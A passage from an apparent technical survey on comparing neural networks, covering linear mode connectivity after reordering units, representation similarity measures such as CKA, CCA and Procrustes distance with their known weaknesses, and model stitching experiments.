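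The repair is to scale and shift each unit in the averaged network so that the mean and standard deviation of its weighted sum lie midway between those of the corresponding units in the two original networks. The originals' means and standard deviations are measured by running a sample of inputs through both networks.

Networks with batch normalisation can be repaired more simply, by recalculating their stored means and standard deviations on a sample of data. Such a network uses these values to put its activations on a standard scale, and after averaging they no longer match its activations. Ainsworth and colleagues recalculated them for ResNet50, so their 67% reduction includes this correction. For the CIFAR-10 experiments they used layer normalisation, which computes its scale afresh for each input and so avoids this problem.

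Rescaling changes the weights without retraining the network, so the repaired network is no longer on the straight line. Rescaling also requires data. A low barrier after the repair is therefore weaker evidence than a low barrier without it, but it still shows that the units of the two networks largely correspond.

### Two networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also built a pair of networks that no reordering connects. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the task is to pick out the quarter where x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B checks them in the opposite order. Everywhere in the square, both output

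−relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂),

which is 0 in the correct quarter and negative elsewhere.

Two layers of two units each have only four possible reorderings, so one can check them all. For two of them, the average of A and B outputs −1 ("no") everywhere. For the other two, it picks out the half of the square where x₂ is greater than x₁. In all four cases, the average is wrong on a quarter of the square, which is no better than always answering "no".

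A and B therefore pass any comparison of outputs within the square but fail the straight-path test. Reordering units cannot fix this, because it moves them only within a layer, and A and B do the same job in different layers. The pair doesn't refute the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand and the conjecture concerns solutions that SGD finds. They infer that ordinary training must favour solutions that can be connected, but they do not know how.

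Refuting the conjecture with trained networks would be far harder. The conjecture is that a suitable reordering exists, and a failed search does not rule that out. Nobody can check every reordering of a large network, and there is no known way to prove that the best one found is the best possible.

The quality of the search for a reordering makes a large difference. When Ainsworth and colleagues ran weight matching through the layers of the two ResNet50 networks only once, the averaged network reached about 7% accuracy on ImageNet. When they repeated it until nothing changed, the average of the same two networks reached 51%. Similarly, they found no straight low-loss path between networks early in training, but Benzing and colleagues (2022) connected networks at initialisation by using reorderings found at the end of training.

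Ainsworth and colleagues randomly reordered a network's units, and weight matching recovered the original order exactly within three or four passes, which is some evidence that the search works well. But a reordered copy has a perfect match to find, unlike an independently trained network. A low barrier therefore shows that a straight low-loss path connects the two networks once their units are matched, but a high barrier could mean either that no matching gives such a path or that the search missed one that does.

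### Transformers trained from scratch

Theus and colleagues compared several kinds of alignment on two small architectures to test how much the wider symmetries of transformers help. One was a vision transformer with 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 256 numbers per token. The other was a GPT-2-style language model with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and 512 numbers per token (about 19 million weights outside its embedding tables), trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The table lists loss barriers on test data.

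| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching, then adjusts the reorderings and the rotation of the residual stream to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. The full version removed the barrier between the vision transformers, but a barrier of 0.41 remained between the single pair of language models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.41 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token falls by about a third. This is a clear loss of quality,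 though far smaller than without alignment.

Learned matching searches for a low barrier, much as the search for a curved path does, but it seems to succeed by refining a correspondence that is already there. Its reorderings of heads and units hardly differed from those weight matching had found without data, and most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. When Theus and colleagues started the learning without weight matching, a barrier remained on CIFAR-10 even after 15 passes through the data.

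Theus and colleagues also aligned two vision transformers of different widths, one with 256 numbers per token and one with 512. Rewriting the narrower network as a wider one that computes the same function makes it possible to draw a straight line between their weights. The loss still rose near the narrower network, but not at some points closer to the wider one. The test can therefore sometimes apply to networks of different widths.

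Whether a path is straight also depends on how the weights are written. Aligning networks with LayerNorm by rotation requires rewriting them first, and a straight line between the rewritten weights may not be straight in the original ones. Tran and colleagues therefore call the result a variant of LMC in their 2026 work on attention.

### Larger models with some parts held fixed

The experiments on larger models mostly retrain only part of the network. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) studied layers that contain several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes for each input. One can reorder the experts along with their gate weights, reorder the units inside each expert, or add the same amount to every expert's gate score. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that the last change never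 affects the barrier.

The researchers replaced the feed-forward part of one or more transformer layers with a randomly initialised mixture of experts, then trained only the new part, three times with different seeds. The models included 12-layer vision transformers on ImageNet and 12-layer GPT-2 models on the text datasets WikiText-103 and One Billion Word. After matching, they found low-loss straight paths in every configuration, with and without sparse gating, in which only a few experts are active for each input. In smaller vision transformers on CIFAR-10, matching cut the loss barrier to between 4% and 11% of its original size.

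Four experts can be ordered in only 24 ways, so Tran and colleagues could try them all. On average, their two methods picked an order between the second and fifth best, with a barrier close to the lowest. Some other orders did about as badly as no matching.

These networks are only partly independent because each pair shares all the layers that stayed frozen. In that respect they resemble Frankle and colleagues' copies from a shared checkpoint more than two separate training runs. Some of the replaced parts also have little effect on performance. When Tran and colleagues put random weights into the feed-forward part of a single layer without further training, performance fell sharply for the first layer but much less for later ones. A low barrier is therefore weak evidence in layers where random weights do little harm, and stronger evidence in the first layer.

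The 2026 work on attention shows how much the frozen layers contribute. Tran and colleagues trained vision transformers, BERT text classifiers, and GPT-2 and Llama language models, and reinitialised progressively larger parts of them:

| Part trained afresh | Low-loss straight path after matching |
|---|---|
| First attention layer | Yes |
| All attention layers | Yes |
| First full transformer layer | Yes, except on ImageNet |
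| Whole model | Only on small datasets |

Aligning the matrices inside each head was necessary to remove most of the loss barrier. In 6-layer models with a new first attention layer, putting the heads in the right order left 62% to 91% of the barrier, while also aligning the matrices inside them left 7% to 11%.

When Tran and colleagues trained the whole model from scratch, they found no connection on ImageNet, WikiText-103, One Billion Word or Enwik8 (text from Wikipedia), despite trying many orders of heads and several seeds. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex as models and datasets grow. But their search could have missed a connection, because the matching they describe aligns heads, the matrices inside heads and ordinary units, but does not include the rotation of the residual stream that removed the last of the barrier for Theus and colleagues' vision transformers.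 Tran and colleagues caution that ruling out LMC would require knowing every symmetry of a deep transformer, and that no existing work describes them all.

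## The same internal representations

When the straight-path test shows a barrier, it is hard to tell whether the two networks differ or the search failed to find the right reordering of their units. Comparing representations requires no such search. One gives both networks the same inputs and compares how far apart a layer in each network places the inputs. These distances do not depend on the order of the units and can be computed for a layer of any width, so one can compare networks of different widths or designs.

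The arrangement also affects what the rest of the network can compute. If two layers place all inputs at the same distances from one another, their activations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The next layer can undo that difference by changing its weights and biases, so it can compute the same things from either set of activations. Comparing the networks' outputs does not provide this information about the earlier layers.

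### Linear CKA step by step

The most widely used score is linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing networks. Let X and Y be two layers' representations of the same n inputs, with one row per input.

1. Centre the activations by subtracting each column's mean. A constant added to a unit's activations then makes no difference.
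2. Form the similarity matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of two rows, which is positive when the layer moves both inputs away from the average in a similar direction. Both matrices are n × n, however wide the layers are.
3. Measure their overlap by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products: ⟨K, L⟩ = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ.
4. Normalise the overlap by the sizes of the two matrices:

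CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), where ‖K‖ = √⟨K, K⟩.

The score is 1 when one similarity matrix is a positive multiple of the other. It cannot be negative, because ⟨K, L⟩ equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. The score is 0 only when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the example network f has activations (0, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 0). The column means are 2/3 and 1/3, so the centred rows are (−2/3, 2/3), (−2/3, −1/3) and (4/3, −1/3). The swapped copy has the same rows with the two columns exchanged. The exchange leaves every dot product between rows unchanged, so the copy's CKA with f is 1.

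In the rescaled copy, the first unit's activation is a tenth of its original value, so the activations are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0.2, 0). The similarity matrices below are multiplied by 9 for the original and 225 for the copy to clear the fractions. These factors cancel in the final score.

| Network | Row for −1 | Row for 0 | Row for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 9K | (8, 2, −10) | (2, 5, −7) | (−10, −7, 17) |
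| Rescaled, 225L | (101, −49, −52) | (−49, 26, 23) | (−52, 23, 29) |

The overlap is 1,953 and the sizes are √684 ≈ 26.2 and √22,986 ≈ 151.6, which gives a CKA of about 0.49. The two networks compute the same function but arrange the inputs differently. In the original, the input 0 is closer to −1 (distance 1) than to 1 (distance 2), while in the rescaled copy it is 0.2 from 1.

### What other measures ignore

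Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of the units in each, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares to give a similarity score. The score stays the same after any invertible linear change to either layer's activations, including the rescaling of single units. The argument for ignoring such changes is that the next layer could undo them.

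Kornblith and colleagues object that this ignores too much. They prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In the small example, the three inputs span only two dimensions after centring, so CCA scores 1 for f and its rescaled copy, but also for f and almost any other network with two hidden units. They add that training depends on the scale of activations, and that the directions in which activations vary most are similar across training runs.

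Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two representations after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. If the representations X and Y are first centred and scaled to Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower values mean greater similarity. Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

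| Measure | Ignores reordering of units? | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores rescaling of single units? | f and its rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.49 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Procrustes, normalised and squared | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.54 (0 is a perfect match) |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |

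Neighbour overlap measured with straight-line distances also stays the same under any change that keeps each input's distances to the other inputs in the same order. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such a change can still lower CKA.

None of the measures in these rows has the same symmetries as a ReLU network. CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap change when single units are rescaled, which is a symmetry of the network, but are unaffected by rotations, which a ReLU layer generally cannot produce by a change of weights. Balancing each unit's input and output weights first, as for aligned weight distance, removes the effect of rescaling and brings CKA between f and its rescaled copy back to 1.

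### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. A good measure should match each layer to the one at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
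| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, three settings | 80.6% to 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

Guessing would be right about a tenth of the time, so CCA did at best slightly better than chance. The RBF kernel replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance, and it did worst when set to give the most weight to close neighbours. All the measures identified layers reasonably well in transformers trained for translation, so CCA does not fail on every architecture.

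CKA between separately trained networks rose towards 1 as their layers became wider, just as the loss barrier between aligned networks shrinks with width. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but more classes. CKA also revealed a fault in a network that repeated its layers eight times, where more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

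This is good evidence that CKA detects something that training reproduces. But the matching test depends on the assumption that layers at the same depth do similar work, and it requires only that the correct layer score higher than the others. A measure could pass even if no two runs had closely matching layers. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, Kornblith and colleagues found that the similarity lay mainly in the directions with the most variation. In the last hidden layer, this shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

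### Moving the score without changing the answers

A layer reads the previous layer's activations through weighted sums, so moving those activations at right angles to all of its weight vectors has no effect on it. CKA can still change a great deal. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with a copy in which some of the inputs had moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the two approaches

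ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D.

Here ρ is the share of inputs that moved, m is the mean of their original centred activations, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the centred activations, and D estimates how many dimensions they effectively occupy. Suppose D is 25 and only one of 10,000 inputs moves, an input of average length. The limit is then about 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

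Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 training images and moved some of them in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and altered representations fell almost to 0, but the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, though it had to move a long way.

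They then manipulated the CKA map of a whole network, which shows the score between every pair of its layers. They continued training a classifier so that its map matched one they had chosen while its outputs stayed close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% beforehand, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them all look different. It was between 85.3% and 85.7% when they made the map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had pushed part of a single class away from the other images, much as in their theorem.

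Similar accuracy does not guarantee the same answers. Based on accuracy alone, two classifiers that are right on 85.9% and 85.5% of images could disagree on as many as 28.6%. Disagreement that large seems unlikely here because the second classifier was trained to reproduce the first one's outputs.

CKA can also be high between networks that have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA, although their filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful for classification. Early layers may still largely preserve the arrangement of the images. If so, a high score there reflects the images more than what the networks learned.

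Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, since these shifts may never occur in many applications. They urge caution mainly when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. That seems right for deliberate manipulation, but outliers also arise in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced the high CKA between later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. A low CKA between two runs is therefore a reason to look for outliers before concluding that the networks work differently.

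Other measures may be more robust to these shifts. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests a score based on latent functional maps, which match two representation spaces. Under perturbations like those of Davari and colleagues, this score dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78, while CKA kept falling.

### Similarity by chance

Two unrelated representations can have a high CKA if there are too few inputs. If each layer has p units filled with independent random noise, their expected CKA on n inputs is roughly

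p/(n + p + 1).

With 1,000 units, this value is 0.50 for 1,000 inputs and still 0.09 for 10,000. It comes from the diagonal of each similarity matrix, which holds each input's similarity to itself. These entries are always positive, and when there are many units and few inputs, they make up much of both matrices, so the matrices overlap even if the layers have nothing in common.

Debiased estimators remove this effect. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses one that sets the diagonals to zero and works on small batches, which avoids keeping the activations for a whole dataset in memory. For random noise, the remaining products are positive about as often as negative, so the score is close to 0 on average. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the same bias in comparisons involving brains.

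Using more inputs also helps. With 100,000 inputs, the expected score for two noisy layers of 1,000 units is only about 0.01.

Two papers can therefore both report "CKA" but calculate it differently. For 1,000 noisy units and 1,000 inputs, one implementation would return 0.50 and another about 0. Researchers also choose the kernel, whether to scale each input's activations to the same length, and how to turn the grid of activations in an image classifier into a single row. Scores from different papers are comparable only if these choices match.

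### Which measure tracks behaviour

The disagreements between measures would matter less if one of them reliably predicted how networks behave. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) began by testing three measures with two simple checks on BERT, a language model that can be trained further to classify text. The measures were linear CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the combinations of units that contribute most to a layer's activations.

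First, they compared models pretrained from different seeds. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA was much better at matching layers at the same depth.

In the second check, Ding and colleagues removed information from a layer, starting with the directions in which its activations varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two models trained from different seeds. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining activations. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

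| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it weights each direction by the variance of the activations along it. Suppose a layer's activations spread ten times as far in one direction as in another, and the second direction is deleted. The variances differ by a factor of 100, and CKA squares them, so the score falls only from 1 to 0.99995, even if the deleted direction carried something the task needs. The squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, still small but about 200 times CKA's drop.

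Ding and colleagues then built larger tests. In each, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and measured how far every other representation was from it, both in accuracy and by each similarity measure. The table gives the rank correlation between these two distances, where 1 means that both put the representations in the same order.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
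|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth, BERT | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions, BERT | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Sentence pairs built to defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
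| Training seed, image classifier | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

No measure did best on every test. CKA did best when the comparison included layers of different depth, and PWCCA did best when directions were missing. Procrustes was close to the best measure in each of the first three tests, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a classical measure that has been neglected.

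The last three rows matter most for deciding whether two complete training runs produced the same model, and every measure did poorly on them. The measures work well when the differences are large, as between an early layer and a late one, but they had little success at ranking complete runs of the same recipe by how they handle unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among these models to give a clear signal, or that it is hard to account for variation from pretraining and fine-tuning at once. Either way, a high similarity score between two runs is weak evidence that they will respond alike to unfamiliar data.

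Another practical advantage of Procrustes is that its unsquared distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if A is within 0.1 of B and B is within 0.1 of C, then A is within 0.2 of C. Davari and colleagues, citing Williams and colleagues (2021), note that CKA doesn't guarantee this, so CKA is a poor choice for tracking a model through a long series of updates.

A later benchmark widened the search for a reliable measure. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) assembled 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. They argue that similarity has no general ground truth, because models can differ in accuracy, robustness, the features they use and much else. Their six tests therefore each assume a different one:

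- Similarity should fall as the difference in accuracy grows.
- Similarity should fall as individual predictions diverge.
- A measure should separate models trained on true labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones.
- It should separate models that rely on an artificial shortcut in the data to different degrees.
- It should separate models trained with different amounts of image distortion or other augmentation.
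- Within one network, layers further apart should be less similar.

The shortcut test comes closest to checking whether two networks reach their answers in the same way. The researchers plant a feature that gives away the correct label in some or all of the training examples, then randomise it in the test data. A measure passes if it scores models with the same degree of leakage as more similar to each other than to the rest. The first two tests check something else, and even the differences in predictions they rely on could come from the final classifier instead of the representation. A measure that suits one of these purposes may fail at another, so the choice of measure should depend on which difference one needs to detect.

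### Calibration and scale in recent models

Even a debiased CKA of 0.6 is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) complains that CKA's values carry no intuitive meaning. Calibration gives them a reference point. One shuffles the inputs of one network so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, recomputes the score many times, and takes a high percentile of the results as the chance level c. With a maximum possible score of 1, the calibrated score is

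(s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

Using the noise figures as rough chance levels, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.56 with 10,000.

Calibrating similarity scores has changed the debate over whether large models' representations are converging. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations approach a shared picture of reality as models become more capable. Their evidence was that neighbour overlap between vision and language models grew with capability. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) calibrated such scores, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but CKA largely did not. They concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge.

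Shi and colleagues dispute this conclusion. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the value this maximum reaches by chance rises with the effective dimensionality of the activations. Among the LLaMA-1 language models, this calibration changed CKA's trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend at both middle depth and the last layer. They regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question.

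Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that it drops sharply on larger sets of inputs if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale. The ten nearest neighbours among 100,000 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,000, so a high overlap on the larger set requires the networks to agree on finer distinctions. When they increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly constant in several of their comparisons.

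*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, by ranking the distances between sentences in each model and correlating the ranks. Over all pairs of sentences from web text, the correlation was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when only pairs within the smallest neighbourhoods, each containing about 0.5% of the sentences, were kept. With neighbourhoods of 20%, it was 0.31.

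The models therefore agreed much better on which sentences are broadly alike than on the finer distances between close neighbours. Wu and Khosla showed in a simulation that an overall score can hide such a gap. They kept the centres of five groups of points in place but shuffled the points within each group. The overall correlation was 0.93, while the correlation between nearest neighbours was −0.16.

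However, closeness inside a model differs from closeness in meaning. The correlation was 0.50 within sets of paraphrases, about the same as the 0.48 among unrelated sentences, and fell to 0.33 within sets of sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in content. Wu and Khosla point out that their results do not contradict those of Gröger and colleagues, since neighbourhoods can agree less than the overall arrangement and still become more alike as models grow.

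## Parts that can be exchanged: model stitching

A similarity score such as CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, but not whether one network's later layers could use the other's arrangement. Stitching tests this by joining the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B. If the hybrid does the task about as well as B alone, B's late layers can use what A's early layers compute.

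### The stitched network and its penalty

The stitched network is

B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early,

where s is a connecting map, usually a single linear layer. Training adjusts only s, while all the weights of A and B stay fixed. The stitching penalty is

min over s of L(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − L(B),

where L is the loss or the error rate. In practice, one trains s on the training data and measures the penalty on test data. A penalty of zero means that A's early layers serve B's late layers as well as B's own do. A negative penalty means that they serve them better.

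The example network f and its rescaled copy show why the map is necessary. The copy's output weights are (10, 3), so feeding it the activations of f at x = 1, which are (2, 0), gives 20 instead of 2. A diagonal map that multiplies the first activation by 0.1 and leaves the second alone gives

10·(0.1·relu(2x)) + 3·relu(−x) = f(x).

The penalty is 0 on every input, although the CKA between the two hidden layers is only 0.49. Stitching in the other direction works too, with a factor of 10 instead of 0.1.

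Real networks also need a map. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without a map and compared the hybrid's outputs with B's. The average cross-entropy was 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for ResNet-20, both worse than the 2.30 that results from giving all ten classes equal probability.

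### The case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in an image classifier's grid of activations. Many of their hybrids came close to the accuracy of the original networks. Some early layers from a network trained to recognise places worked in AlexNet, even though AlexNet classifies objects.

In 2021, two groups independently developed stitching into a way of comparing networks. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks that differed only in their initial weights. ResNet-20 hybrids kept nearly all of B's accuracy at most layers. The worst case, a cut after the first convolution, kept 80%, and wider networks did better. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried different optimisers, with and without batch normalisation, and matched every pair they tried.

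*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) argues that stitching reveals things a geometric score cannot. If 1,000 units of random noise are added to a layer, CKA falls, but the stitching penalty stays the same because the connecting map can give the new units zero weight. The penalty is also easier to interpret than a CKA score, because a 3% penalty means three fewer correct answers in a hundred. And because stitching has a direction, it can show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ.

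Their main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| How A differed from B | Result of putting A's early layers into B |
|---|---|
| Random seed only (six architectures, CIFAR-10) | Error rose by at most about 3 points, whatever the layer |
| A learned its features without labels (ImageNet) | Error rose by at most about 5 points |
| A learned only to tell animals from objects, or had 10% or 50% random labels | The first half of A's layers did as well as B's own |
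| A had only random labels | Even the first half did worse |
| 25,000 training images for A, 10,000 for B | Error fell |
| 5,000 training images for A, 10,000 for B | Little change at the first few layers, clearly worse in the middle |
| A was wider than B | Error fell; narrow layers in a wide network did not help |
| A trained for longer than B | Error fell |

The result for learning without labels is striking because the training methods have little in common. The ImageNet experiments used SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, which build features from unlabelled images and use labels only for a simple final classifier. In a similar experiment with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3%, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

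Stitching layers from a network trained on more data into a weaker network improved it, so the weaker network's late layers could use the features those layers had learned. Bansal and colleagues then trained the first three and last three layers of a ResNet-18 on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the whole dataset. The result was within about 3 points of a fully trained network.

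Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak conjecture that almost any two networks A and B from the same training procedure are "stitching-connected": the layers of A before any cut can be joined to the layers of B after it, through a linear map, with little loss in performance. In convolutional networks, this map can be merged into a neighbouring layer, so every hybrid has the original architecture. Moving the cut from the first layer to the last then gives a series of working networks that starts at B and ends at A. Unlike the straight paths between aligned ResNets, this series did not require unusually wide networks. But stitching is an easier test to pass, because a linear map can correct far more than a reordering of units can.

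### How much the connecting map may do

The choice of allowed maps determines how strict the test is. Each row of this table allows every map in the rows above it.

| Allowed map | Differences between A and B that it can remove |
|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | None |
| Reordering | The order of units |
| Rotation or reflection | Also any change that preserves distances between inputs |
| Linear or affine | Also the scale of single units, mixtures of units, unused units and constant shifts |
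| Several layers | In the end, any difference except information that A has discarded |

Allowing more maps can only lower the smallest possible penalty. The identity is suitable mainly for networks that branched from a shared checkpoint, such as fine-tuned copies of one BERT model. At the other extreme, a map with several layers could learn the task by itself from almost any activations. Retraining all of B's late layers has the same drawback. When Bansal and colleagues retrained them on top of a network with random weights, the result could perform as well as with a trained network.

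Csiszárik and colleagues tested how close the necessary map is to a reordering by penalising maps with many non-zero entries. A reordering of d units has only d non-zero entries out of d². Maps fitted to B's activations lost accuracy abruptly once 80% to 90% of their entries were zero, while maps trained on the task retained more accuracy. The researchers conclude that the units of two networks do not usually correspond one to one. This is consistent with the difficulty of removing the loss barrier between networks of ordinary width by reordering units alone.

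Even a linear stitching map can learn part of the task itself. To check how much, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high when the cut was deep in the network, so the map could not make up for the missing training there. The penalty was low at the first few layers, so a successful stitch there is weak evidence that A and B have learned the same thing. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends the same baseline for measuring unwanted learning by the map.

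A high penalty also needs a baseline, because training may fail to find a good map even when one exists. Stitching a network to itself provides that baseline. The identity map would give a penalty of exactly 0, so any penalty that remains comes from training the map.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used this baseline to compare small language models that use GeLU, a common activation function, with ones that use SoLU, which was designed to make units easier to interpret. At every layer, putting SoLU layers into a GeLU model raised the loss more than putting GeLU layers into a SoLU model. Part of this difference could be an artefact, since SoLU models were also easier to stitch to themselves. But both mixed combinations had a higher loss than a GeLU model stitched to itself, so difficulty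 in training the map cannot explain the whole increase in loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that SoLU layers hold less useful information. They tested only models with three or four layers.

### Successful stitches between different networks

A low penalty shows that the hybrid gives good answers, but not that the map has matched A's activations to B's. Consider f and its swapped copy, whose output weights are (3, 1). The correct map exchanges the two activations. But a diagonal map that multiplies them by 1/3 and 3 also works:

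3·(relu(2x)/3) + 1·(3·relu(−x)) = f(x).

At x = 1, the copy's output layer now receives (2/3, 0), which is what it would normally receive for x = −2/3. The answer is right, but it comes from the unit that should respond to negative inputs.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, saw signs of this in small ResNets. They stitched layers that were far apart and still reached high accuracy, as long as A's layer came later in its network than B's. They suspected that the maps were producing activations that differed from B's own but happened to give similar results.

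Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the suspicion with ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched each layer to every layer, including itself, and checked which was most similar. This should always be the layer itself within a single network, and the layer at the same depth when comparing two networks. They compared training the map on the task with "direct matching", which fits the map to B's own activations and ignores the labels.

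| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on the task, scored by accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

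With the usual method, three quarters of the transformer layers seemed more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Each map started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this check, so training on the task must have caused the failure. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the trained maps produce activations that B's late layers don't normally receive but that happen to trigger the right answers.

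A more serious objection is that stitching can join networks that rely on different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit had its own background colour, so a network could classify an image by the digit's shape or the background colour. They trained one network on images where only the shape predicted the label, and others on images where only the colour did. All were over 98% accurate on the main dataset.

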